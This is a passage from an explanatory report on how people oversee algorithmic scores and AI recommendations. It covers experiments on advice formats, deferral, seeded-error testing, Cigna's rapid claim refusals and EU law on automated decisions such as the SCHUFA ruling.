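| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation did clearly better than those shown options to avoid, but their advantage over unaided physicians could be chance. They also did much better than the recommendations themselves. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar plan, for example by keeping the suggested amount of fluid but changing the drugs that raise blood pressure. Physicians shown several options were more likely to pick one of them, whether the options were good or bad.

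Sivaraman and colleagues think a simple recommendation gave the physicians something definite to react to, while a list took attention away from the patient. One participant complained, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." A few said advice they disagreed with had made them think harder about the case.

This result may not extend to decisions about whether to investigate a family. A physician can accept part of a treatment plan, but a supervisor can only investigate or close the call. The physicians also had information that the AI lacked, including findings from physical examinations and scans. The researchers chose cases in which the advice was likely to be weak, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat a recommendation that is nearly always right.

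### Explaining the score

An explanation is supposed to let people check a score instead of just trusting or rejecting it. The meal experiment shows how this can fail even when the error is visible. The simulated AI made its mistakes by overlooking the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the picture could have noticed the omission. The explanation also gave the carbohydrate savings and flavour similarity for each suggested replacement, but these figures could be accurate even when they concerned the wrong ingredient.

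Most people did not make the comparison. When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion and explanation accepted the wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time. In one version, the screen also showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but this made no significant difference. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designers should not assume people will make the effort to think about an explanation.

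Everyone who saw the AI's suggestions also saw explanations, so the experiment does not show that explanations made people's decisions worse. People with forcing functions saw the same explanations and made fewer mistakes. This suggests that an explanation is more useful to someone who has already considered the question or has had to wait for the answer.

On the Allegheny hotline, a list of the program's inputs could likewise have reassured screeners instead of alerting them to records the program had missed. To expose such an error, an explanation has to lead screeners to the original records, for instance by linking each fact to its source document and showing which searches returned nothing.

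### Telling people what the score leaves out

Another approach is to tell officials which relevant facts the program cannot take into account. Researchers call these facts "unobservables". Kenneth Holstein, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues tested such reminders in an online experiment published in 2023. The reminders changed how people combined the program's output with the missing facts, but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate. The effect depended on how much people already knew about the subject.

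In 2022 Anna Kawakami and colleagues reported interviews and observations at a child-welfare agency. How much workers there relied on a score depended partly on what they knew about a family that was missing from the program's data. To use this knowledge well, workers need to know what the program has counted. Some caseworkers in Douglas County wrongly expected criminal records to raise the score, and a line on the screen explaining what the score counts could have prevented this mistake.

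*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes an online hiring game with a reminder on every screen that players knew which job each applicant wanted and the algorithm did not have this information. Players often overrode the algorithm when the job was decisive. But everyone who received recommendations also saw the reminder, so the game can't show how much the reminder contributed.

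People may misunderstand even clear information. Of the 961 players who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question wrong about how their algorithm worked. Better-designed recommendations clearly helped the players who answered every question correctly, but the results for the others were mostly too uncertain to show a benefit.

People already tend to see too many exceptions to a score, and reminders of missing facts could worsen this tendency. If a screen displays "this score does not consider the new report", the screener knows to check the report, but not how much a worrying sentence in it should change the risk. An office that has the data could add how often such facts have appeared in cases with good and bad outcomes.

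A fixed list of missing fields would be of little use for a model that reads the whole file. The screen would have to show details specific to the case, such as the date of the newest document the model read, any pages it could not process, and the fact that its input did not include audio of the telephone call.

### Arguments for and against each option

A program could set out the evidence for and against each possible action, without recommending one, and leave the choice to the official. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed such a design in 2023 and called it "evaluative AI". For a call to the hotline, the program might list two earlier injuries as a reason to investigate and a recent visit by a social worker as a reason to close the call. The official could then check what supports or undermines the option they favour, without first having to decide whether to accept a recommendation.

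The customised GPT-4 in the trial by Everett and colleagues did something similar. After giving its own diagnoses, it pointed out where they agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticised both. In an earlier trial that used the same cases and marking scheme, doctors had gained no significant benefit from an ordinary version of the model. The comparison and criticism may explain why doctors did better in the newer trial, but those doctors were also more used to AI. Only 8 percent had never used a generative model, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial.

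The trial tested the whole package, so the value of the arguments alone remains unknown. The arguments were also missing in 10 percent of the cases in which the doctor judged first, because the AI left out the joint analysis.

Balanced arguments can also mislead. If a screen always gives three reasons to investigate and three to close, a clear case will look doubtful. If the program chooses how many reasons to give, or puts the strongest ones first, it is in effect making a recommendation. An official could detect this by comparing the program's arguments with the file, but that would take time, and the time it takes is already the design's main drawback. The physicians who disliked receiving opposing options had only a few treatments to compare, while a caseworker might have to read a page of arguments for every family.

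### When the program should give no recommendation

The surest way to keep a score from influencing a person's decision is not to show it. Under deferral, the program withholds its score in some cases and leaves the decision to a person. The basic rule is to defer a case if the person's expected loss is lower than the program's. A person's expected loss is the average harm from their mistakes in cases that look the same to the program.

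Suppose, as before, that missing a child in danger does 4 units of harm and a needless investigation does 1. Family A has a long record with the county, and the program puts the risk at 80 percent. Family B is new to the county, and the program puts the risk at 30 percent. Past cases show that without the program, screeners miss 6 children in danger and needlessly investigate 10 families in every 100 cases like A, for a loss of (6 × 4 + 10 × 1) / 100, or 0.34 per case. In every 100 cases like B, they miss 5 children and needlessly investigate 20 families, for a loss of 0.40 per case.

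| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Program's expected loss from closing the call | 0.80 × 4 = 3.20 | 0.30 × 4 = 1.20 |
| Program's expected loss from investigating | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 |
| Screener's expected loss | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Better decision-maker | Program | Screener |

If the program decided both cases, both families would be investigated, for a total expected loss of 0.90. The total would be 0.74 if the screener decided both, and 0.60 if the program decided A and the screener decided B.

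An uncertain prediction is not enough reason for the program to pass a case to screeners. If screeners had an expected loss of 0.75 in cases like B, the program should keep that case too, however uncertain its prediction. Deferral works best where officials can get information that is unavailable to the program, for example by questioning the caller about a family with no records.

To apply the rule, an office needs data on how its staff decide without the program and how those cases turned out. An office that has shown everybody the score for ten years may have no such data. The data can also go out of date, because staff who receive only the difficult cases may become better at them, or may get tired and lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. And staff who know the rule can infer from a missing score that the program is expected to do worse than they would.

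The rule also does not specify whether the program decides the cases it keeps or only makes a recommendation. If it decides them, nobody is there to notice that the jail record belongs to another man. If it only makes a recommendation, a person can override it, though automation bias may remain a problem. McLaughlin and Spiess cite research by Noti and Chen, who found that withholding advice in some cases made people rely more on the advice they did receive.

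The person and the program can also work on a case together. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) models a choice between an AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who has seen the AI's assessment, using 4,770 readings of chest X-rays by 159 radiologists. It applies a fixed penalty whenever a radiologist takes part, so consulting one is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than that penalty. The analysis leaves out the readings in which radiologists also had the patient's clinical history, so it omits one of the main reasons for consulting them.

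Offices could also be selective about when they make people judge first. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only when they are likely to improve the final decision. That would avoid slowing down routine cases, but the office would have to predict where its staff and its program will go wrong.

### Recommendations that allow for the person's response

Designers usually try to make each recommendation as accurate as possible, as if people would follow it automatically. McLaughlin and Spiess instead judge a recommendation by the decisions people make after seeing it. In their model, a hiring manager may see "hire", "don't hire" or nothing. They ask what the manager would do in each case, and assume that a recommendation can only move the manager towards the recommended action. The manager then either complies or ignores the advice. The total loss has two parts:

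loss from final decisions = loss if the manager followed every recommendation + change in loss from how the manager actually responds

When the program gives no recommendation, the first part counts the decision the manager would have made without any program. Ordinary deferral minimises only this part. McLaughlin and Spiess minimise the sum, which can lead to a recommendation that would be worse if everyone followed it.

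Suppose ten applicants look identical to the program. Six want to be engineers and would be good at it, while the other four want to work in communications and would be bad at it. The manager knows which job each applicant wants and recognises that the engineers are good, but is unsure about the others. The most accurate single recommendation is "hire", which is right for six of the ten. A manager who follows it hires all ten and makes four mistakes. If the program recommends "don't hire" instead, the manager overrides it for the engineers, follows it for the other four, and makes no mistakes.

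The hiring game worked on this principle. Its 1,083 participants each decided on 25 imaginary applicants and could earn a bonus for a correct decision. They knew each applicant's intended job, while the algorithm knew only a personality type. Engineers were always good, and about half of the other applicants were. Participants received one of four kinds of recommendation or none:

| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
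|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate across all applicants | 76.2% |
| Most accurate across all applicants, but withheld in some doubtful cases | 78.8% |
| Most accurate for applicants other than engineers | 81.6% |
| Most accurate for applicants other than engineers, but withheld in some doubtful cases | 80.1% |

Someone who made perfect use of either the job or the personality type alone would have been right 76 percent of the time. All the designs that took account of what people already knew did better. Participants overrode 25.6 percent of the best design's recommendations, compared with 19.7 percent of the ordinary accurate algorithm's. The rate was higher because the best design depended on their overrides.

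The special recommendation's reliance on overrides is also its weakness. In the example with ten applicants, a manager who follows every "don't hire" rejects six good engineers, which is worse than the four mistakes under the ordinary recommendation. The special recommendation is better only if the manager overrides it for more than a third of these engineers. A tired or frightened official might not override it, and a new one might not know that the office expects it. The office would also find it hard to explain to a rejected engineer why its program recommended against someone it had reason to think was good.

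The game made overriding unusually easy, since every player could see that all engineers were good. Officials rarely have such a decisive fact. For real offices, McLaughlin and Spiess propose using past decisions to find where staff tend to make mistakes, and recommending a different action in those cases. This assumes that people are more willing to take advice where they would otherwise have gone wrong. The example of the bail judges who confidently relied on missing telephone numbers suggests that this is not always true.

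### Three months of reviewing an AI

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, which is too short to show what happens when checking a program becomes routine. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, rather than scores about people, and commented on the assistant's answers. The researchers studied how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught.

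By the first workshop, six weeks in, the tutors found the task repetitive and did not know whether their comments had any effect. In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another and send messages to students. They also received comments on their own feedback, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had written.

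The filter made the work less monotonous, and sharing conversations gave the tutors a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their corrections mattered, because they could not regularly see the assistant change. They had used the new interface for only about three weeks, so some of its appeal may have been novelty. The filter could also weaken error checking, because reviewers who choose the most interesting cases may never open the dull ones, and a mistake there could go unnoticed for months.

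Several tutors valued the task because they learned from it, such as how a language model responds to instructions. Faas and colleagues warn that this could make reviewers less independent, because people who learn from a system may come to judge it by its own standards. A caseworker who has learned to assess families by studying a program's scores could have the same problem, even if the screen hides each score until the caseworker has decided.

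The tutors also disagreed with one another, and sometimes contradicted themselves, about what the assistant should have done. They asked for a common standard. The interface could show them where they disagreed and let them discuss it, but the teaching team still had to decide how much help the assistant should give a student.

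## What must an organisation provide, and how can it check?

To override a wrong score, people need authority, time, skill and information beyond the score. They also need protection from punishment for reasonable overrides, and feedback on how their earlier decisions turned out. Rejecting the score should take no more work than accepting it, but even a well-designed screen is of little use to an official who has ten seconds for each case. Much of the evidence for these conditions comes from leaked documents, court filings and interviews, because few experiments have changed one condition at a time.

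*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for human oversight, arguing that an organisation must assign the job to someone and should judge the oversight by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. The person must understand enough to see when to step in, and must have the power to do so. If the person lacks either, the organisation creates an illusion of control, in which somebody is responsible for preventing harm but can't prevent it.

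### 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna is the best-known example of an organisation giving reviewers too little time. Its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system checks whether a test or treatment is on an approved list for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for refusal as "not medically necessary", and a company doctor signs the refusal. PxDx matches codes instead of predicting risk, but the doctor is in much the same position as an official who sees a recommendation on a screen.

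In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported, based on internal Cigna documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening patient files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 refusals would have taken only 100 hours. The number of refusals per doctor also suggests very short reviews. One doctor reportedly refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if the doctor had done nothing else for eight hours a day over 40 working days, each claim would have received less than ten seconds.

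In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna calls the 1.2-second average inaccurate but gives no other figure. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Cigna told ProPublica that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody goes without care because the reviews happen after treatment. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary.

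More time helps reviewers only if they can use it to look at information the system has not used. Even on Cigna's account, its doctors mostly saw what the system had already used. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. An outside reviewer later read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. A company doctor who only compared the codes again would probably have upheld the refusal, however long the comparison took.

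Refusing a claim also took less work than approving one. A doctor could refuse 50 claims with a few clicks, but would have had to examine a claim individually to find a reason to pay it. Critics of the UK Home Office's tool describe a milder version of this imbalance.

A congressional committee and the US Department of Labor opened inquiries. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits, but allowed some of them to pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests). According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge relied on Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care.

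By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). On 30 October, the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate, and the trial is scheduled for November 2027.

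### Penalties for slow or independent work

Cigna also timed doctors who reviewed recommendations from nurses. A time limit can discourage people from checking these recommendations, just as it can with machine scores. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that a company spreadsheet allotted four minutes to a request for advance approval of treatment. Cigna called this the average time, but Debby Day, who worked there from 2005 to 2022, described it as a maximum.

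The journalists worked out a formula that reproduced most of the doctors' productivity scores:

productivity score = number of cases × minutes allotted per case ÷ minutes worked

A doctor who spends eight minutes on each case allotted four minutes scores 50 percent. In 2020 Day's managers told her to reach at least 70 percent or risk dismissal. A score of 70 percent would allow her 5.7 minutes per case.

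Day said she used the extra time to catch mistakes. In one file, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck, but the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. A doctor who accepts a recommendation can skip such checks, so a penalty for slow work falls mainly on doctors who might override the recommendation.

Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, although managers might discuss it with an unusually slow doctor. It also argued that pressure for speed would not encourage refusals, because approving everything would be faster. Day and another former Cigna doctor said refusing was quicker, because the nurse had already written the explanation.

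*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes a more direct penalty. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built the tool nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of rehabilitation the patient should need. According to the newsletter, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the tool's estimates, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

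On a 20-day stay, 1 percent is about five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. A tool that staff must match this closely is no longer an indication, although UnitedHealth has said that it is only a guide and does not determine coverage.

Day also asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and said nobody would tell her. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only if their field has regular patterns and they have enough opportunity to learn them. A doctor who never hears which refusals were overturned lacks that opportunity.

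### Authority on paper and in the office

A rule that requires a supervisor to approve overrides does not necessarily make them rare. On the Allegheny hotline, about a third of the calls covered by such a rule were not investigated.

Polish job-centre clerks could change the profiles that a computer program assigned to unemployed people, but they hardly ever did. In 2019 AlgorithmWatch reported that clerks lacked time, feared repercussions from their superiors or assumed that the program was objective. The first two reasons come from working conditions, which a warning about automation bias would not change.

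*How context matters* (2025), a multi-method study of the same Polish system, argues more generally that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automation, and neglected the setting in which caseworkers supervise it. The study finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape their oversight. In a job centre, for example, policy might limit the help attached to each profile, while the organisation decides how long a clerk has with each person. An office that improved only its software could still see few useful overrides.

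Conditions can also get worse after an organisation introduces a system. AUTO-WELF (2025), a brief from a research project on automation in welfare services, notes that new systems often change caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities. If managers give staff more cases because the system saves time, staff may lose the time set aside for checking.

### Learning the job with a score

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared Allegheny hotline workers who had learned to screen calls before the scoring program was introduced with those hired afterwards. They examined 28,736 calls from December 2016 to December 2019, adjusting for the month, the supervisor, the allegations and the people involved. Each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for the 11 senior workers and 1.1 for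 the 16 newer ones. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the increase is about 15 percentage points for the senior workers and 21 for the newer ones.

The newer workers were not noticeably worse than senior workers at handling wrong scores. When the software fault made a score too low and the call did not need a supervisor's approval to close, senior workers were 14 points more likely to investigate than when the score was correct, and newer workers were 15 points more likely. This counts against the idea that staff coped with the fault because they had learned the job without a score. The newer workers may have picked up the same habits from colleagues, or looked at the correct records before they saw the score.

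The study did not measure the quality of decisions, so it does not show whether following the score more closely made newer workers' decisions worse. Some senior workers may rely on the score too little. Experience also does not fully explain the pattern, because temporary workers followed the score about as closely as senior workers did.

Evidence from medicine suggests that experienced people can lose a skill. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 percent of the time afterwards.

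The doctors were highly experienced, so they had not failed to learn the task. But the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so a heavier workload in the second period might also explain the fall. Spotting a growth on a video is also different from judging a family, where the effect may be larger or smaller.

Losing the skill to decide without the AI matters mainly when the AI may be unavailable or when staff are expected to notice its mistakes. An organisation that relies on staff to catch mistakes could have them decide some cases without the score, so that they keep practising. A child-welfare office, for example, could ask new screeners to do this for their first few months.

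### Why a target for overrides backfires

Setting a minimum override rate, as managers might do if they suspect that staff are accepting every score, can increase errors. Suppose a program is wrong in 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Staff override it 20 times, correcting 15 errors and adding 5, which leaves 10 errors. If a manager then demands an override rate of 5 percent instead of 2 percent, staff have to override another 30 cases. Even if these include all five errors they had missed, the other 25 overrides create new ones, and the total rises from 10 to 30.

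A maximum override rate forces staff who have already reached it to leave known errors alone. The right rate also changes whenever the program improves or the mix of cases changes. An unexpected override rate is a reason to look at some files, but managers should not reward or punish anyone for it.

### Hiding known errors among real cases

An organisation can test reviewers more directly with seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong scores placed among real ones. Airports have long done something similar with Threat Image Projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After responding, the screener sees a message showing that the threat was artificial and whether they caught it. Airports can therefore measure how many of these threats screeners catch, and screeners get immediate feedback on spotting threats that almost never appear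 in real bags.

Suppose a welfare office seeds 40 errors and its reviewers catch 10, or 25 percent. With so few tests, their true catch rate could be quite different. The Wilson formula gives a 95 percent interval for it:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of seeded errors, and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.25 and *n* = 40, the result is 0.27 ± 0.13, or about 14 to 40 percent. The office can be fairly sure that its reviewers miss more than half of such errors, but it can't tell whether they catch one in seven or two in five.

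| Seeded errors | Caught | Share caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 4% to 62% |
| 40 | 10 | 25% | 14% to 40% |
| 400 | 100 | 25% | 21% to 29% |

If eight reviewers share the 40 errors, each sees only five. A reviewer who catches one of the five might be very poor at spotting errors or better than average, so it would be unfair to discipline anyone on such a result.

The office also has to know how often reviewers override ordinary scores, because reviewers who override a quarter of all scores at random will catch about a quarter of the seeded ones. If they override only 3 percent of ordinary scores but 25 percent of seeded ones, they can evidently tell the two apart to some extent.

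A catch rate applies only to the kinds of error that the office seeded. Reviewers might notice a jail record that belongs to another man and still miss a score that is slightly too low. To measure omission errors, an office must seed falsely reassuring scores as well as alarming ones. If a language model supplies written reasons, the office must also change them to match the seeded score, or the mismatch will reveal the test.

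Frequent tests also make people more alert. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a task like baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. A test with many seeded errors may therefore overstate how many errors reviewers catch in their ordinary work.

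Making seeded errors as rare as real ones would avoid this, but the test could take years. The Allegheny hotline receives nearly 15,000 calls a year. If one score in 1,000 were wrong and the county seeded errors at the same rate, it would need almost three years to seed 40. An office may do better to seed errors more often and accept a result that somewhat overstates how often staff catch real ones, especially as the extra alertness is useful in itself.

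### Who could be harmed by a seeded error

In an airport test, the bomb exists only on the screen, so missing it harms no one. A false score about a real family could lead to a needless investigation or leave a child in danger. In the example above, reviewers missed 30 of the 40 errors, so without a safeguard the test could have caused wrong decisions for up to 30 families. The risk is also highest where reviewers are poor and the test is most needed, because they let more of the false scores through.

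The safest method is to use closed cases with the names and dates changed. No live decision depends on them, and the office may already know how they turned out. But staff may recognise such a case as a test, especially if they can usually phone the family or open live records.

If an office does plant false scores in live cases, the software should hold each decision until it has told the reviewer about the test and restored the correct score. A different reviewer should then decide, because the first has seen the false score and might be influenced by it. The office should leave out urgent calls, where even a short delay is dangerous, and delete the false score from every record that another official might read. Someone outside the unit should approve the plan and be able to stop it.

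Staff should know that tests take place, though not when, so that they are not tricked without any warning. But a screener who knows about the tests may assume that a strange score is one of them and that the software will correct it. The office has to make clear that staff should treat every score as real. It should also tell the public that it runs such tests, since families have a stronger claim than staff to know about experiments with their cases.

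### Second decisions, outcomes and patterns

An office can also measure a score's influence without showing anyone a false score. It has second officials decide a random sample of cases again, using the same files but without seeing the score or the first official's decision. Suppose the first officials' decisions match the score in 95 percent of these cases and the second officials' in 80 percent. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the score changed the decision in at least 15 percent of cases.

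That figure does not show whether the changes were improvements. To find out, the office could send the disagreements to a panel that doesn't know which official saw the score, or wait for the outcomes. Having two officials decide each sampled case doubles the work on those cases, but it gives staff practice in deciding without a score.

To audit outcomes, an office should follow a random sample of both overrides and accepted scores. Looking only at overrides would miss every error that staff failed to correct. Appeals are a poor substitute because the people who appeal are not typical. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. If 500 of 10,000 patients appealed and 400 won, at least 400 refusals would have been wrong, but the total could be as high as 9,900 because the insurer would know almost nothing about the other 9,500. A careful review of 200 refusals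 chosen at random would narrow this range a great deal.

Comparing workers' decisions can reveal inconsistency that reviewing one file at a time would miss. Cheng and Chouldechova's estimates imply that newer hotline workers were 6 percentage points less likely than senior ones to investigate similar calls with a displayed score of 13, which is about the average. A family's chance of an investigation seems to have depended partly on who answered the telephone. But supervisors sometimes gave complex cases to senior staff, which may account for part of the gap.

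Rates for different groups need the same care. At the same displayed score, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate calls about Black children than calls about white children. The gap fell to 0.2 points once Cheng and Chouldechova allowed for the software fault, which had inflated white children's displayed scores more often. A manager who saw only the first figure might have blamed the staff for a gap that was mostly due to the fault.

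Gaube and colleagues distinguish between overseeing single decisions as they happen and overseeing the system as a whole. Hotline staff oversaw single decisions well, but they did not know about the software fault, which lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch. An office needs someone whose job is to collect the cases where staff disagree with the score and check whether they have a common cause.

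### Who pays for a real review

Proper review is expensive if the program's main purpose is to save labour. If Cigna's doctors had spent four minutes on each of the 300,000 refusals, they would have needed 20,000 hours instead of 100. That is about two months of full-time work for 60 doctors. Cigna sent its productivity spreadsheet to just over 70 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the PxDx list, told ProPublica that reviewing every refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and add to the cost of medicine.

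Proper review can remove the reason for automating, because it can cost more than automation saves. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars. At $200 each, reviewing these claims would have cost $3.6 million a year, $1.2 million more than refusing them would have saved.

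A shorter review might have been affordable. At $150 an hour for a doctor's time, a four-minute review would have cost $10, and all 17,800 would have cost $178,000. But this assumes that the records are already on screen and that four minutes is enough to read them. Language models could lower the cost further by finding the relevant passages in a long record. The doctor would still need time to check those passages, and would not see anything the model had left out.

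Real review is easier to provide where the program was never meant to replace anybody's work. A hotline worker in Allegheny spends 25 to 35 minutes on a call and its report, with or without a score, and checking the score against the family's records adds little to that. Real review is much harder to provide for an insurer that uses a program to avoid opening files.

When an organisation saves money by skipping review, other people lose time or money. Van Terheyden waited seven months and went through two rounds of appeal over a $350 bill, and most patients would have paid or gone without the money. If the organisation does pay for review, premiums or taxes may rise to cover the cost, or other families may wait longer.

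An organisation that can't review every case can limit the harm by automating only decisions in the person's favour. Cigna told Becker's that PxDx pays correctly coded claims automatically and saves its doctors' time for more complex reviews (*Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*). This is a sensible use of automation if the doctors spend the saved time on the claims they refuse. The insurer can pay claims that are too small to be worth a doctor's time, as Cigna did with the nerve test before adding it to the list.

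## When does the law treat the score as the decision?

The legality of a decision can depend on whether a person or a machine made it. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. A bank that turns down everyone below a certain score may therefore be breaking the law, even if an employee signs every refusal. Courts and regulators have had to work out how much the employee must do before the decision counts as a human one.

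### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, this right works as a ban, so it applies even if nobody objects. An organisation may make such a decision only if at least one of these conditions holds:

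- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police forces.

European regulators reject a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would let a company avoid the ban by paying somebody to click "confirm" on every case. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) cites their joint guidelines in its consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under those guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement".

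The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had.

### The woman who was refused a loan

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

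A German court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The judges went through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" that affects somebody. The judges concluded that the term is broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.
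2. *It must rest solely on automated processing.* SCHUFA's software produced the score without human judgement, and nobody disputed this.
3. *It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.* The German court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a score that is too low leads to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected her significantly, although SCHUFA itself had refused her nothing.

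The Court concluded that calculating a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case the decision occurs when the score is calculated, so it matters much less whether a bank employee later signs the refusal.

The judges also explained that a narrower reading would have left OQ with no one to ask how the score was reached. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it under the rules on automated decisions. The bank would have to explain its own decision if that was automated, but it usually doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

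Under the ruling, a company in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores if one of the three exceptions applies and it provides the safeguards that go with that exception.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court set no threshold for when a lender draws strongly on a score. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out, it relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. Other courts will have to establish lenders' behavior for themselves, and a high rate of refusals is weaker evidence of strong reliance on the score than it appears.

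Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 90 of them anyway because their incomes were too low, the score accounts for only 8 refusals. If they would have refused 40, it accounts for 58. The refusal rate is 98 percent in both cases, but the score determines most of the outcomes only in the second. US immigration officers' near-total agreement with recommendations to detain was hard to interpret for the same reason. A court could distinguish the two cases if the bank had staff decide some applications again without seeing the score.

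The ruling also concerned two separate companies, one that calculated the score and one that used it. Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning within a single agency. The public employment service had a program that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work, and the service's advisers made the final decisions about support. The court held that the program's result could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what the advisers did, and sent the case back to a lower court.

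A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to learn which of her data the check had used and how, in terms she could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

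The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from being a ban with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise among the member states, which surfaced by March 2026, appeared to have dropped the change.

### What the AI Act requires

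Whether the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions applies depends on how much a person contributes to the decision. The EU's AI Act instead requires organisations to ensure that human oversight is effective, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include many used in recruitment, credit assessment, law enforcement and migration.

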